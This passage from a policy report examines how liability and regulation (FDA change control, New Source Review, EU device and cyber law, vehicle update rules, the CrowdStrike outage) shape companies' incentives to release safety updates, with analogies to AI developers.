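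Their explanation is that these caps mainly protected doctors, who decide which devices to use. Fear of a malpractice suit gives a surgeon a reason to choose a device that makes a bad outcome less likely, and a cap weakens that reason. In support of this, the drop in patents was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopedics, and too small to detect in dentistry and optics. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general decline in a state's inventiveness probably doesn't explain the drop. However, states choose whether to adopt caps, and those that do may differ from the others in ways the comparison misses. Many of the lost patents would also have come from practicing physicians, whose inventions have little in common with a manufacturer's repairs to its own product.

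*Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) looked at manufacturers more broadly, comparing large American firms with different liability costs in the mid-1980s. It found that, at their average level, these costs raised research and development spending relative to firm size by 15%. The effect was positive at low to moderate costs and negative at very high ones. Because the study compared different firms rather than the same firms before and after a change, the relationship may not be causal. A firm with complicated products may both pay more for liability insurance and do more research. Still, the reversal at very high costs fits DuPont's experience.

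Fear of harm can have a similar effect without any change in liability law. In October 2009 the public learned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans, because its staff had set up the scanner wrongly. *The New York Times* ran more than 20 articles on medical radiation over the next two years. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared the years before and after:

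| Outcome | Compared with | Change after the publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Patents on controlling or shielding radiation | Patents on other features of radiation-based imaging equipment | About 110% more |
| Applications to sell new radiation-based imaging devices | Applications for other medical devices of similar risk | About 30% more |
| Replacements and major upgrades of CT scanners | The same for chest X-ray machines | About 25% more |

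The increase in applications came from devices whose makers mentioned radiation dose in their safety summaries. The figure for replacements and upgrades is especially useful here because it covers equipment that hospitals and clinics already owned.

Some of the improvements were simple, such as a warning when a dose passed a set limit. Others had drawbacks that an AI developer would recognize. Engineers had known since the 1970s how to construct images using much lower doses, but they had shelved the method because each slice took 45 minutes. On modern computers it could cut radiation by up to 90%, but it was still slower than the usual method, and radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the pictures. Manufacturers invested heavily in it once their customers cared enough about radiation to accept these drawbacks.

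Adding a dose alarm did not look like an admission of fault by the scanner makers, because news coverage blamed the hospital's settings and the FDA concluded that the manufacturers had broken none of its rules. In the notation of the patch decision, *G* rose while *P* stayed low. Many defendants lack this advantage, as would a developer whose own chatbot gave the harmful answer. The effects of customers' demands and official pressure are also hard to separate in this case, because Congress held a hearing and the FDA suggested specific improvements to the industry.

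### How much liability adds

Pressure from customers and regulators may be the main reason companies make products safe, even when the law also makes companies liable. Polinsky and Shavell, in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that this is true of many widely sold products, such as cars and drugs. Buyers avoid products known to be dangerous, and regulators watch them closely, so lawsuits can improve safety only where these pressures fall short. Polinsky and Shavell report that studies of several widely sold products found no measurable gain in safety from liability. For every dollar that victims receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when few people buy a product, and stronger still when the victims never bought it.

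John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied in the same journal, in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, that this argument fails even if only deterrence and compensation matter. The later device studies give them some support, since doctors' liability seems to have increased demand for new devices, and firms turned toward safer designs during lawsuits. But lawsuits were active in only 0.4% of the combinations of firm, category and year that Galasso and Luo examined. Liability could therefore strongly affect the few firms being sued and still have too small an average effect for an industry-wide study to detect.

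Popular chatbots fit only part of Polinsky and Shavell's description. Many people use them, and news of a scandal can spread quickly. But no American agency approves chatbots before release as the FDA approves drugs, and users can rarely tell whether one model handles a crisis better than another. Even if liability had little effect on safety in general, it could still discourage some updates. A company with strong commercial reasons to sell a safe product could still delay a particular fix because its lawyers were worried about a pending case.

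### Old power plants under the Clean Air Act

Evidence on rules triggered by changes comes mainly from air pollution regulation. Rules that grew out of the American Clean Air Act of 1970 required new power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing plants until their owners made "major modifications". According to *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004), the contentious part of this program, called New Source Review, was that an owner who modified an existing plant had to bring the entire plant up to the standards for new ones.

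Suppose a more efficient turbine would cost $10 million and save $15 million in fuel. The owner of an exempt plant would normally buy it, but not if installing it also meant adding $100 million of pollution controls. The owner would then keep the old turbine and go on burning as much coal and emitting as much pollution as before. The rule, which lawmakers intended to make the air cleaner, therefore made it expensive to upgrade the dirtiest plants.

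Owners also had trouble telling which work was exempt. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the New Source Review Program Needs Reform*, from a conservative think tank, describes how Wisconsin Electric proposed in 1988 to replace worn steam drums and air heaters at five old generating units. The company considered this exempt as routine maintenance, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decided that it did not qualify because it would extend the plant's life. According to the Cato Institute's *New Source Review*, from a libertarian think tank, the agency raised few objections to such upgrades before 1994. It then gave oversight of them to a separate enforcement unit, which sued owners over maintenance done years earlier.

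List and colleagues examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and more than 2,200 closures. They used propensity score matching, which compares plants with a similar estimated chance of facing the stricter rules of New Source Review. They found that New Source Review slowed modifications and did little to hasten the closure of dirty plants. Matching can only account for differences that appear in the data, so the owners who held back from modifying their plants may have had other, unrecorded reasons.

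Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, studied how coal-fired power plants responded to the tougher enforcement. They found that owners cut capital spending at the plants most vulnerable to enforcement, but they found no discernible effect on the plants' emissions or on inputs other than capital. One possible reason for the lack of a discernible effect on emissions is that some of the abandoned projects would have kept old plants running longer or harder. Similarly, a count of postponed AI updates would overstate the harm if many of those updates had nothing to do with safety.

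The exemption probably did more damage than the postponed upgrades. Bialek and co-authors (2022) estimate that exempt boilers would have emitted a third less each year if they had been subject to the standards for new ones. Owners ran these boilers more and retired them later than they otherwise would have. A rough calculation puts the cost of the extra sulfur dioxide at up to $65 billion a year. Most of that damage could have occurred even if no owner had put off a repair, because it comes from letting old plants meet a lower standard for decades.

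### From devices and power plants to AI models

The AI Act's exemption for older high-risk systems and the EU's treatment of older medical devices both work much like the exemption for power plants. The value of such an exemption depends on how long its owner can keep using it. If the exemption saves $5 million a year, an owner who modifies a plant with 30 years left gives up $150 million, ignoring interest. A developer that modifies a model it plans to replace in 18 months gives up $7.5 million, and the replacement may end the exemption anyway. The incentive to leave a chatbot unchanged should therefore be far weaker. But the AI Act's exemption applies to whole systems, and a hospital might keep the same diagnostic system for ten years, which would make the incentive to leave it unchanged stronger than for a chatbot.

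Device makers could also delay changes for longer than AI developers can. A seven-year lawsuit would outlast several generations of models, and a developer that released nothing in that time would lose its customers. A developer could instead include the fix in its next model along with hundreds of other changes, which would make it harder for a plaintiff to single out any one of them. None of the measures in these studies would capture such a fix, or an edited system prompt, because developers don't patent most of their repairs and a patch to a hosted chatbot needs neither a new factory nor an FDA application.

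A developer that sells access to a general-purpose model is in a position closer to DuPont's. It may earn very little from, say, small counseling apps, but if one of them goes bankrupt after a user's suicide, the family may sue the developer because it has money. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where suppliers might withdraw for this reason, since many of the companies building on their products are small and the harms are hard to predict. Unlike DuPont, the developer can make the product safer by retraining the model or adding a filter. But if counseling apps bring in almost no revenue, it may be cheaper to ban them from using the model.

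## How medical device makers behave under change control

Galasso and Luo's studies of device makers mostly counted new products and patents. Fixes to software that hospitals already use come under change control, the rules on which changes a maker must test, record or submit to a regulator before release. Specialists in AI devices say makers often leave their models unchanged after sale. Both the work of getting a change approved and the fear of being sued over it could explain this, but there is much more evidence about approval.

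### When a software fix needs a new submission

Most AI devices reach the American market through a 510(k), a filing in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. Federal rules require a new 510(k) before the maker changes the device in a way that "could significantly affect" its safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to its intended use. The maker can't sell the changed device until the FDA clears it. The maker decides whether a change requires a new 510(k), but it must record its reasons, and FDA inspectors can ask to see them.

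A software change with a significant effect on a device may need FDA review whether the effect is good or bad. According to FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), a maker that changes its software to reduce a known risk, or in response to injuries, will probably need a new 510(k) if it intends the change to make a significant difference. An important safety update is therefore more likely to need review than a cosmetic one. Under the EU's liability directive, by contrast, a change that only lowers an existing risk is not a substantial modification.

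The guidance makes room for some fixes. Suppose a program looks for tumors in chest scans:

| Change | New 510(k)? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Close a security hole, with no other effect | Probably not | Only strengthens cybersecurity |
| Correct a bug that makes the program skip the last images in a scan | Probably not | Restores what the FDA cleared |
| Add a second warning about blurred scans, when the first works well | Probably not | The existing protection is already effective |
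| Add a first warning about blurred scans, after the program missed tumors in them | Probably | New protection against serious harm |
| Retrain the model to find many more small tumors | Probably | Significant effect on clinical performance |

The exception for restoring the cleared version suits ordinary software better than AI. If a program skips images that its specification requires it to read, engineers can show that the fix only corrects a mistake. But a trained model that misses tumors in younger patients may be working as cleared, because its specification set only an average accuracy. Improving it for those patients would then be a change to the device.

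The FDA also tells makers to compare each new version with the last one it cleared, not with the version immediately before, so small changes add up. If five updates each raise the program's sensitivity by one percentage point, the maker must assess the fifth as a change of five points. But a maker waiting for clearance of a large fix can release smaller ones in the meantime, as long as they work independently of it.

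### Approval in advance

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a maker get listed changes approved before it makes them. Congress gave these plans a clear legal basis in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, asks for three documents:

- a description of modifications, which lists each planned change and how it should affect the device's performance;
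- a modification protocol, which sets out the data, retraining methods, tests and pass marks, and how the maker will release the update and tell users;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

The FDA reviews every listed change along with the device. The maker can then release a listed update without another filing if it follows the protocol and the update passes the tests. If the maker can't follow the protocol, it will probably need a new submission. If it departs from the plan and releases the update anyway, the device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it or ask a court to stop the sales. The maker never has to use the plan, though, and can skip a listed change or file for it in the ordinary way.

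Change control plans work better for routine improvements than for fixing unexpected faults. The FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data or accepting images from a new type of scanner. The repair for an unexpected fault is often not in the plan, and adding it generally requires a new submission. Asking for a plan can also complicate the approval of the device itself, because if the maker and the FDA can't agree on the plan, the maker may have to withdraw it to get the device authorized.

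### Fibresolve, from first filing to second version

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a lung-scarring disease that doctors struggle to tell apart from more than 200 others. When scans are inconclusive, doctors may have to cut out a piece of lung, which is dangerous for some patients. Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyzes a CT scan and reports that it is either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive". Its results are for specialists, who weigh them with the patient's other tests.

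Imvaria applied to the FDA in June 2022 through the De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes a test on 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF. Fibresolve flagged 41% of the patients with IPF (its sensitivity), while five experts flagged 13%. It left 87% of the other patients unflagged (its specificity). Imvaria had set goals of sensitivity no worse than the experts' and specificity above 80%, and Fibresolve met both.

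The FDA objected that Imvaria had picked the easier comparison for both sensitivity and specificity. The experts were following strict guidelines and diagnosed IPF in few patients, so their sensitivity was easy to beat. Their specificity was 96%, but Fibresolve only had to beat 80%. The agency still authorized the device in 2024 because it saw a "small probable benefit" for a disease that is hard to diagnose. It also ordered a further study on modern scans because the test scans dated from 2005 to 2018.

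FDA records show that Imvaria filed for a change control plan on June 30, 2025, and got it on November 7, 130 days later. The plan, as FDA (2025) summarizes it, allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, train it on new data and add information other than images, such as age, sex and lung function. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as part of the original authorization, but the FDA's letter shows that it came with the later filing. Imvaria still had to wait for a review, but that one review can now cover several updates.

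Version 2 combines the original model with a new one of a different design, which also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air someone can breathe out. If any of this information is missing, Fibresolve uses version 1 instead. To pass, version 2 needed a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. The maker also had to show that it was less than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on each measure.

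| Patients | Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| All 300 | Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| 137 with the thin-slice scans Fibresolve is meant for | Sensitivity | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| 137 with the thin-slice scans Fibresolve is meant for | Specificity | 82.5% | 84.5% |

Version 2 passed, but the improvement was slight. Across all 300 patients, it found three more of the 83 with IPF and wrongly flagged three fewer of the 217 without it. The versions disagreed about ten patients, so version 2 must have been right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Under the ten-point margin, a version slightly worse than the first could have passed, provided it met the fixed minimums.

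A more serious weakness is that Imvaria tested version 2 on the same 300 patients as version 1, with the same old scans that had worried the FDA. If a company keeps testing new versions on one group of patients, it may choose a version that happens to suit that group. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, who include Imvaria's chief executive, acknowledge that this was not a new independent test. The update also did not fix one of Fibresolve's main weaknesses, as both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF patients whose lungs still worked fairly well.

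Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that under the older rules such an improvement could have taken years to reach patients. Imvaria had results for version 2 less than nine months after the FDA cleared the plan, which supports the idea that the burden of getting approval matters. Neither the study nor the FDA's documents discuss whether Imvaria worried about lawsuits.

### How many makers have a plan

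Few companies have followed Imvaria. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4%, had a plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports what the public documents for those 43 disclosed:

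| Element | Share of plans |
|---|---|
| List of modifications | 90% |
| Modification protocol | 83% |
| Plan for notifying users | 74% |
| Impact assessment | 72% |
| All four | 72% |

The public documents may omit details that are in a maker's plan, because makers can withhold trade secrets. Of the plans that described how users would learn of a change, 70% relied on labels or instructions, and 30% committed the maker to contacting users directly. A doctor who doesn't reread the instructions might not notice that the software has changed.

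Dabek and colleagues call the low uptake a possible "missed opportunity" and attribute it to "unidentified barriers". Uptake is probably low partly because the plans are new. The FDA authorized the first one in the third quarter of 2023 and did not finish its guidance until December 2024. Some makers may also have no changes planned, or may not want to complicate their first application.

Fear of liability could also be a barrier, because the public can see in a plan what a maker thinks it can improve. Fibresolve's plan, for example, lists "reductions in biases" as one reason for training on new data. If a patient from an underrepresented group sued over a missed diagnosis, a lawyer could cite that line to argue that Imvaria knew of a problem. This is only a possibility, and Dabek and colleagues did not study makers' motives.

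Their count also covers plans, not updates. Makers can update a device without a plan by filing again, and some plans may never be used. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) write in *AEGIS* that makers generally lock AI devices once they are on the market, but give no figures on how often makers release updates. Recall records would be a poor substitute because they leave out the faults that makers didn't act on.

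Problems with a locked model can also be hard to detect. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 injuries and malfunctions that the FDA recorded for 823 AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review found the FDA's reporting system inadequate for judging whether the devices were safe. One reason is that a model can slowly become less accurate as patients or equipment change, without any single event for a hospital to report.

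Afdideh and colleagues propose software that would catch such a decline. It tests each retrained version of a model, decides whether the maker may release it, and separately raises an alarm if the version already in use seems to be failing. In one test, they fed it corrupted data about patients with possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The retrained model caught only 43% of cases, so the software rejected it and raised the alarm about the older one. A real maker in that position would have no replacement ready, and it would hold a dated record of the failure that a plaintiff could use.

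### Older devices and static models in Europe

European device law has no equivalent of the American plans yet. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, independent organizations called notified bodies check all but the lowest-risk devices, and a significant change can require a new assessment. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues write that the paperwork and cost often lead makers to sell devices whose AI model never changes (*The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, 2026). Their team includes a lawyer and an employee of the device maker Philips, who are well placed to know. But the claim rests on expert judgment, and they give no figures for how many makers do this or how many useful fixes patients miss as a result.

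In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) to EU medical device law, and legislators were still debating it in late August 2026. The AI Act already has a similar exemption for planned changes. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but expect it to help only with changes a maker can foresee. They add that US experience shows that much depends on what the regulator will accept.

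Makers of older devices have a stronger reason to avoid changes. The regulation replaced more lenient directives, and it lets companies keep selling many devices certified under those directives until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type. A company loses this right if it significantly changes the device's design or intended purpose, and the device must then meet the new rules straight away. Unlike the exemption for old American power plants, this one has an end date.

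Official guidance, MDCG 2020-3, softens the rule. It generally treats bug fixes and security patches as non-significant changes, and it exempts corrections that a national authority has reviewed and accepted. A new algorithm or diagnostic function usually counts as significant. For example, if an older program miscalculates drug doses because of a rounding error, the maker can correct the arithmetic and keep the program's transitional status. If the underlying formula is unsafe for children, a maker that wants to replace it would need to persuade an authority to accept the replacement as a correction, or have the whole program certified under the new rules.

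This guidance covers only the transitional rules. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the AI Act's "substantial modification" has no direct counterpart in device law, so the same update may pass one test and fail the other. Liability law, however, encourages safety updates, because the EU's new liability directive denies a maker that leaves out a necessary safety update the defence that the defect arose after the product reached the market. Leaving a device unchanged may therefore minimise approval costs but expose the maker to expensive liability claims.

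### The belief that security patches need approval

Device makers have sometimes told hospitals that they couldn't fix a device because of the FDA, even when the FDA disagreed. GeekDoctor's *The security risks of medical devices* (2013), a blog post about managing hospital technology, describes devices from a major manufacturer that still ran Windows NT, a 1990s operating system for which patches were no longer available. Manufacturers had previously claimed that they couldn't patch or upgrade their software because any change would require a new FDA review. The hospital built firewalls around the devices instead.

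*Medical Devices*, an FDA notice archived in October 2012, explained that security patches typically need no approval, although makers should test them before installation. At a health technology conference in 2017, an FDA official was still correcting the belief that patches need approval, according to Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS 2017* (2017). An FDA fact sheet also lists this belief as a myth and replies that makers "can always update a medical device for cybersecurity".

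According to the notice, the reason for this policy is that most security patches reduce the risk of a computer attack and do not address a health risk from the device itself. A repair that does address such a risk may not get the same treatment. The FDA's Suzanne Schwartz, quoted in MedTech Intelligence, compared security changes to enhancements but said that some would need review. When a maker has to file for a change that may affect security, such as a new encryption method, it must supply all the security documents required for a new device, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. This could be hard for a maker whose device predates those requirements.

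It is hard to know how many makers sincerely believed the myth. Testing a patch on an old device costs money and earns little, and blaming the FDA is easier than telling a hospital that its device is no longer worth supporting. An adviser to the American Hospital Association told MedTech Dive that vendors sometimes respond to a security problem by telling the hospital to buy a new device. Neither approval rules nor liability would explain that commercial motive. But if some makers did believe the myth, they were holding back useful fixes because of a rule that didn't exist.

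A hospital could try to install the patch itself, but TechNation reports advice from ECRI, a patient safety organization, that a hospital applying a patch the manufacturer has not validated risks taking on the manufacturer's liability for later problems. Contracts and warranties may add to this risk. A cautious hospital may therefore leave a known vulnerability open until the manufacturer acts, even though it has the patch and the staff to install it. A business that runs an AI model from published weights is in a similar position when it considers adding its own safeguards.

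### When federal approval blocks a lawsuit

The evidence from Fibresolve, Dabek and colleagues, and the European experts is about approval, as is the myth about security patches. ECRI's advice is about liability, but it concerns hospitals. For makers, the most direct link between approval and liability is preemption, the principle that federal law can override state law. If federal approval blocks a patient's claim, a maker has to consider whether changing the device would put that protection at risk.

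The leading case is *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the 2008 Supreme Court ruling that Galasso and Luo used in their study of device makers. In 1996, a doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter in Charles Riegel's artery beyond the pressure stated on its label. The balloon burst and Riegel needed emergency surgery. He and his wife sued under New York law over the catheter's design, labeling and manufacture. The FDA had reviewed the catheter through premarket approval, its most demanding process, in which the maker must show that a device is reasonably safe and effective.

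A federal statute bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from or add to federal ones. The Court held that premarket approval creates federal requirements for the individual device, because the maker needs the FDA's permission to change the approved design in ways that affect safety. A jury that found the design unsafe would in effect impose a different requirement. Patients can still sue if the maker broke a federal requirement and state law imposes a matching duty.

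A 510(k) gives much weaker protection. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a design claim over a pacemaker part cleared this way, because the FDA had asked mainly whether the part was equivalent to an older one, not whether it was safe. Most of the roughly 1,450 AI devices the FDA has authorized went through the 510(k) process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). A PCCP probably doesn't give these devices more protection. The FDA examines each listed change, but it still asks whether the changed device would be substantially equivalent to an earlier one. The makers of these devices have little protection to lose by updating, so preemption gives them little reason to freeze a model.

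Fibresolve's position is less certain because the FDA first authorized it through the De Novo route. In doing so, the FDA also set special requirements for devices of the same type, including a warning that doctors should not rely on the software alone. Imvaria could argue that these requirements block a claim that Fibresolve should have carried a different warning. They would help less against a claim that version 2 was badly trained, because they include little about how to train it.

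The harder cases involve devices with premarket approval. An approved heart monitor might have a plan that allows its maker to retrain the AI model every year. Suppose one year's version passes all the required tests but misses a dangerous rhythm that the previous version would have caught, and a patient dies. The maker would argue that *Riegel* protects the new version, because the FDA had to find the device reasonably safe and effective with each listed change before approving the plan, and the law then allowed the maker to make those changes without seeking approval again.

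The family would reply that the FDA approved a procedure and never saw the retrained model. If three candidate versions passed the tests and the maker chose the cheapest to run, the FDA did not make that choice. The maker's argument seems stronger when the complaint is about something the plan fixed, such as the pass mark, than when it is about a decision the plan left to the maker. The family would have a stronger claim if the maker skipped a required test, because it could argue that the maker broke both the federal requirement and a matching state duty. The courts do not appear to have settled how *Riegel* applies to these plans.

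A patient might also sue because the maker did not make a change listed in its plan. Before plans existed, a maker could argue that it needed the FDA's permission first, but a plan gives it that permission in advance. Even so, the maker would probably win under the statute's wording, which forbids states from adding to the federal requirements. The FDA treats listed changes as optional, so a state duty to make one would be an added requirement.

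In the patch decision, full protection lowers the firm's share of the harm from both the old flaw (*a*) and the fix (*b*), so it removes a legal reason to update along with a legal reason not to. This is consistent with Galasso and Luo's finding that lawsuits no longer seemed to slow applications for these devices after 2008. But if courts protected the original model and not the versions made under a change control plan, *a* would stay low while *b* rose, and freezing the model would become the legally safer choice for the firm. Few AI devices have premarket approval, so such a ruling would directly affect only a small number of makers.

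## Duties to patch software and lawsuits over faulty updates

Device makers often treat security patches as optional and subject to the regulator's approval. European law will soon require makers of many ordinary software products to fix security holes for years after the sale, even if a court would not hold them liable for leaving the holes open.

### A duty to fix security holes

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and connected devices. Its stated targets include widespread vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker can exploit) and infrequent security updates. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must deal with vulnerabilities effectively throughout a product's support period. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, that period must last at least five years unless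 people will use the product for less time. Manufacturers must also keep testing the product and revise their tests as new threats appear.

Annex I of the regulation requires makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, where technically feasible, to supply security updates separately from new features. Customers can then accept a fix even if they dislike a new feature. An AI developer would find it hard to separate the two if the fix involves retraining, because the same weights produce everything the model does. A filter or an edited system prompt would be much easier to release separately.

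As of December 2026, manufacturers have to report problems but do not yet have to fix them. Since 11 September, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first deadline of 24 hours (Jones Day, 2026). They must also report severe security incidents. These duties extend to products already on the market. The only provisions that took effect earlier concern the bodies that will assess products, and Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) dates them to June.

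The deadline runs from when the maker becomes aware of the problem. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, an independent guide, the Commission considers a maker aware once an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The official reporting platform doesn't yet record when a maker became aware of an exploited vulnerability, so the maker must keep its own evidence. Until the duty to test begins in 2027, a company that would rather not report has some reason to assess a suspicious flaw slowly.

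### When a security fix makes a new product

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, as under the AI Act, a substantial modification creates a new product that may need a new conformity assessment. Most security fixes avoid this. Under Recital 39, an update that lowers the security risk without changing the product's intended purpose is not substantial, even if it changes how the product performs. By contrast, the more a fix improves safety, the more likely the FDA is to want to review it.

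A new feature can be a substantial modification, even when it is released with a security fix, because it may give attackers another way in. A company that bundles the two may therefore have to delay the fix until the feature has been assessed.

The regulation also gives makers of older products little reason to avoid changing them. Orrick reports that, under the Commission's guidance, a company that substantially modifies a product from before December 2027 does not have to bring the entire product into compliance. The AI Act gives the vendor of an older recruitment tool no such relief, because a significant design change makes the tool subject to all the high-risk requirements. However, the Commission's guidance isn't binding, and a court could read the regulation more strictly.

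Under recital 40, a company that has released a substantially modified version can stop issuing security updates for earlier versions, provided that their users can switch without paying for the new version or for changes to their hardware or software. Suppose a company sells a model that businesses run on their own computers, and the next version needs twice as much memory. Some customers would have to buy new machines, so the company would have to keep patching the old version for them.

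### Which AI products the regulation covers

Software that people only reach over the internet usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. According to Orrick's summary of the guidance, the regulation covers software that users download, install or otherwise receive to run themselves, so a chatbot on a website is probably exempt.

The same chatbot may lose that exemption if its developer also offers a phone app. Recital 11 covers remote processing by the app's maker if the app needs that processing to perform one of its functions. A chatbot app can't answer anything without the model, so the hosted model probably counts as part of the product. If a counseling company builds an app on another developer's model, the app is a product, but recital 12 excludes cloud services that the company wasn't responsible for developing.

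Even where the regulation applies, it covers only cybersecurity. If a malicious web page tricks an AI agent into sending out a user's files, the agent has something close to an ordinary vulnerability. When a chatbot gives dangerous details to a person in distress, there is no attacker, so the regulation probably doesn't require the developer to fix the chatbot. Recital 51 does cover attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter the behavior of high-risk AI systems, but a user who persuades a chatbot to ignore its safeguards isn't clearly a third party.

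### Updates that consumers can demand

The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 is broader in that it covers online services and is not limited to security. It applies when a consumer pays for digital content or a digital service or, in most cases, supplies personal data instead. The trader must supply the updates needed to keep the product "in conformity" and tell consumers about them. Conformity essentially means that the product matches the contract and has the quality and security that people can reasonably expect. The duty lasts for the length of the contract for a subscription, or for as long as the consumer can reasonably expect for a single purchase.

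A consumer could argue that a chatbot with a known flaw in its answers about self-harm lacks the quality people expect. The consumer can ask for a repair, a lower price or an end to the contract, while national law decides whether damages are due. The developer risks losing a subscription fee of perhaps €20 a month, which is a weak incentive to fix the flaw unless many users complain or a consumer group sues.

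Article 19 limits changes that go beyond what conformity requires. The contract must allow such a change and give a valid reason for it, and the trader must notify the consumer clearly and charge nothing extra. Consumers can usually cancel within 30 days if the change makes the service noticeably worse for them. The trader can avoid this by letting consumers keep the unmodified version at no extra cost, as long as that version still conforms.

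If the self-harm fix was needed to keep the chatbot in conformity with the contract, a novelist whose chapters it now refuses has no right to cancel under Article 19. If the fix went further than necessary, the developer might still prevent the novelist from cancelling by leaving the old version available. This gives the developer a slight legal reason to freeze a model for some users, unless the old version is too unsafe to conform.

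| How people get the model | Cyber Resilience Act | Digital Content Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | Usually outside | Covers consumers who pay or, in most cases, supply personal data |
| Developer's phone app | Probably covers the app and the model behind it | Same |
| Another company's app | Covers the app, probably not the model | The app's seller owes the updates |
| Free open-source weights | Usually outside if the developer doesn't make money from them | Usually outside |

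### Updates to cars

Vehicle rules cover how to deliver an update in more detail than when a company must write one. UN Regulation 156, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024, requires a carmaker to have a certified system for managing software updates. For each update, the carmaker must identify the affected vehicles and check whether the change involves anything that authorities approved, such as braking or steering. If it does, the carmaker may need to extend the approval before releasing the update. If an installation fails, the car must return to its previous software or enter a safe state.

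In 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator told carmakers not to use over-the-air updates to hide defects or escape responsibility. They also require carmakers to file these updates before sending them out. Under American recall law, a carmaker that discovers a safety defect must notify the regulator and owners even if it can repair the cars remotely. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars over their driver-assistance system and repaired them with a software update.

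If Ben-Shahar's model of recalls is right, a company that has to announce a fix may prefer not to make one. Carmakers are less free to avoid repairs because American law also requires them to fix safety defects they know about. Nobody appears to have published counts of vehicle updates before and after these rules, so it is unclear whether carmakers now send fewer. Even a fall in the total wouldn't show that the rules discourage safety fixes, since carmakers might have stopped shipping half-tested features.

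### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent Windows machines a small file that Falcon would use to recognize new attack methods. Falcon expected a list of 21 pieces of information when it used the file, but another part of the program supplied only 20. Earlier files of the same type caused no trouble because they never checked the missing piece. The July file did check it, which made Falcon read past the end of the list and crash Windows.

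Falcon runs so deep in the operating system that many machines crashed again each time they restarted, and staff had to repair them by hand. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million computers. The update was meant to protect customers from attackers, so it was a safety update in the ordinary sense.

CrowdStrike's checking software had passed the file because it contained the same error about the number of inputs. The company had also sent the file to everyone at once, because it released changes to its main program in stages but did not do so for these smaller files. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites two security experts who thought that a gradual rollout, starting with 1% of users, would have prevented a major failure. A first wave of that size would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines.

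Within weeks CrowdStrike published an account of the causes and described its changes. It fixed the faulty code, added tests, began to release these files in stages and gave customers more control over when they receive them. It kept sending the files, and in September 2024 one of its executives told a congressional subcommittee that the company released 10 to 12 such updates every day. The company described updating more carefully rather than less often, though no public count shows whether the number of updates later fell.

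Fear of lawsuits may have contributed to CrowdStrike's changes, but customers and politicians were also furious, and the company announced the main ones before Delta sued. CrowdStrike also had little choice but to keep releasing updates, because a security product that can't recognize new attacks soon becomes worthless. An AI developer whose old model still attracts customers is under less pressure to keep changing it.

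### What Delta can recover

Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights after the outage and took longer to recover than its rivals. 2LT, an Australian radio station, reported that the airline estimated its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia in October 2024, and its claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud and a product defect.

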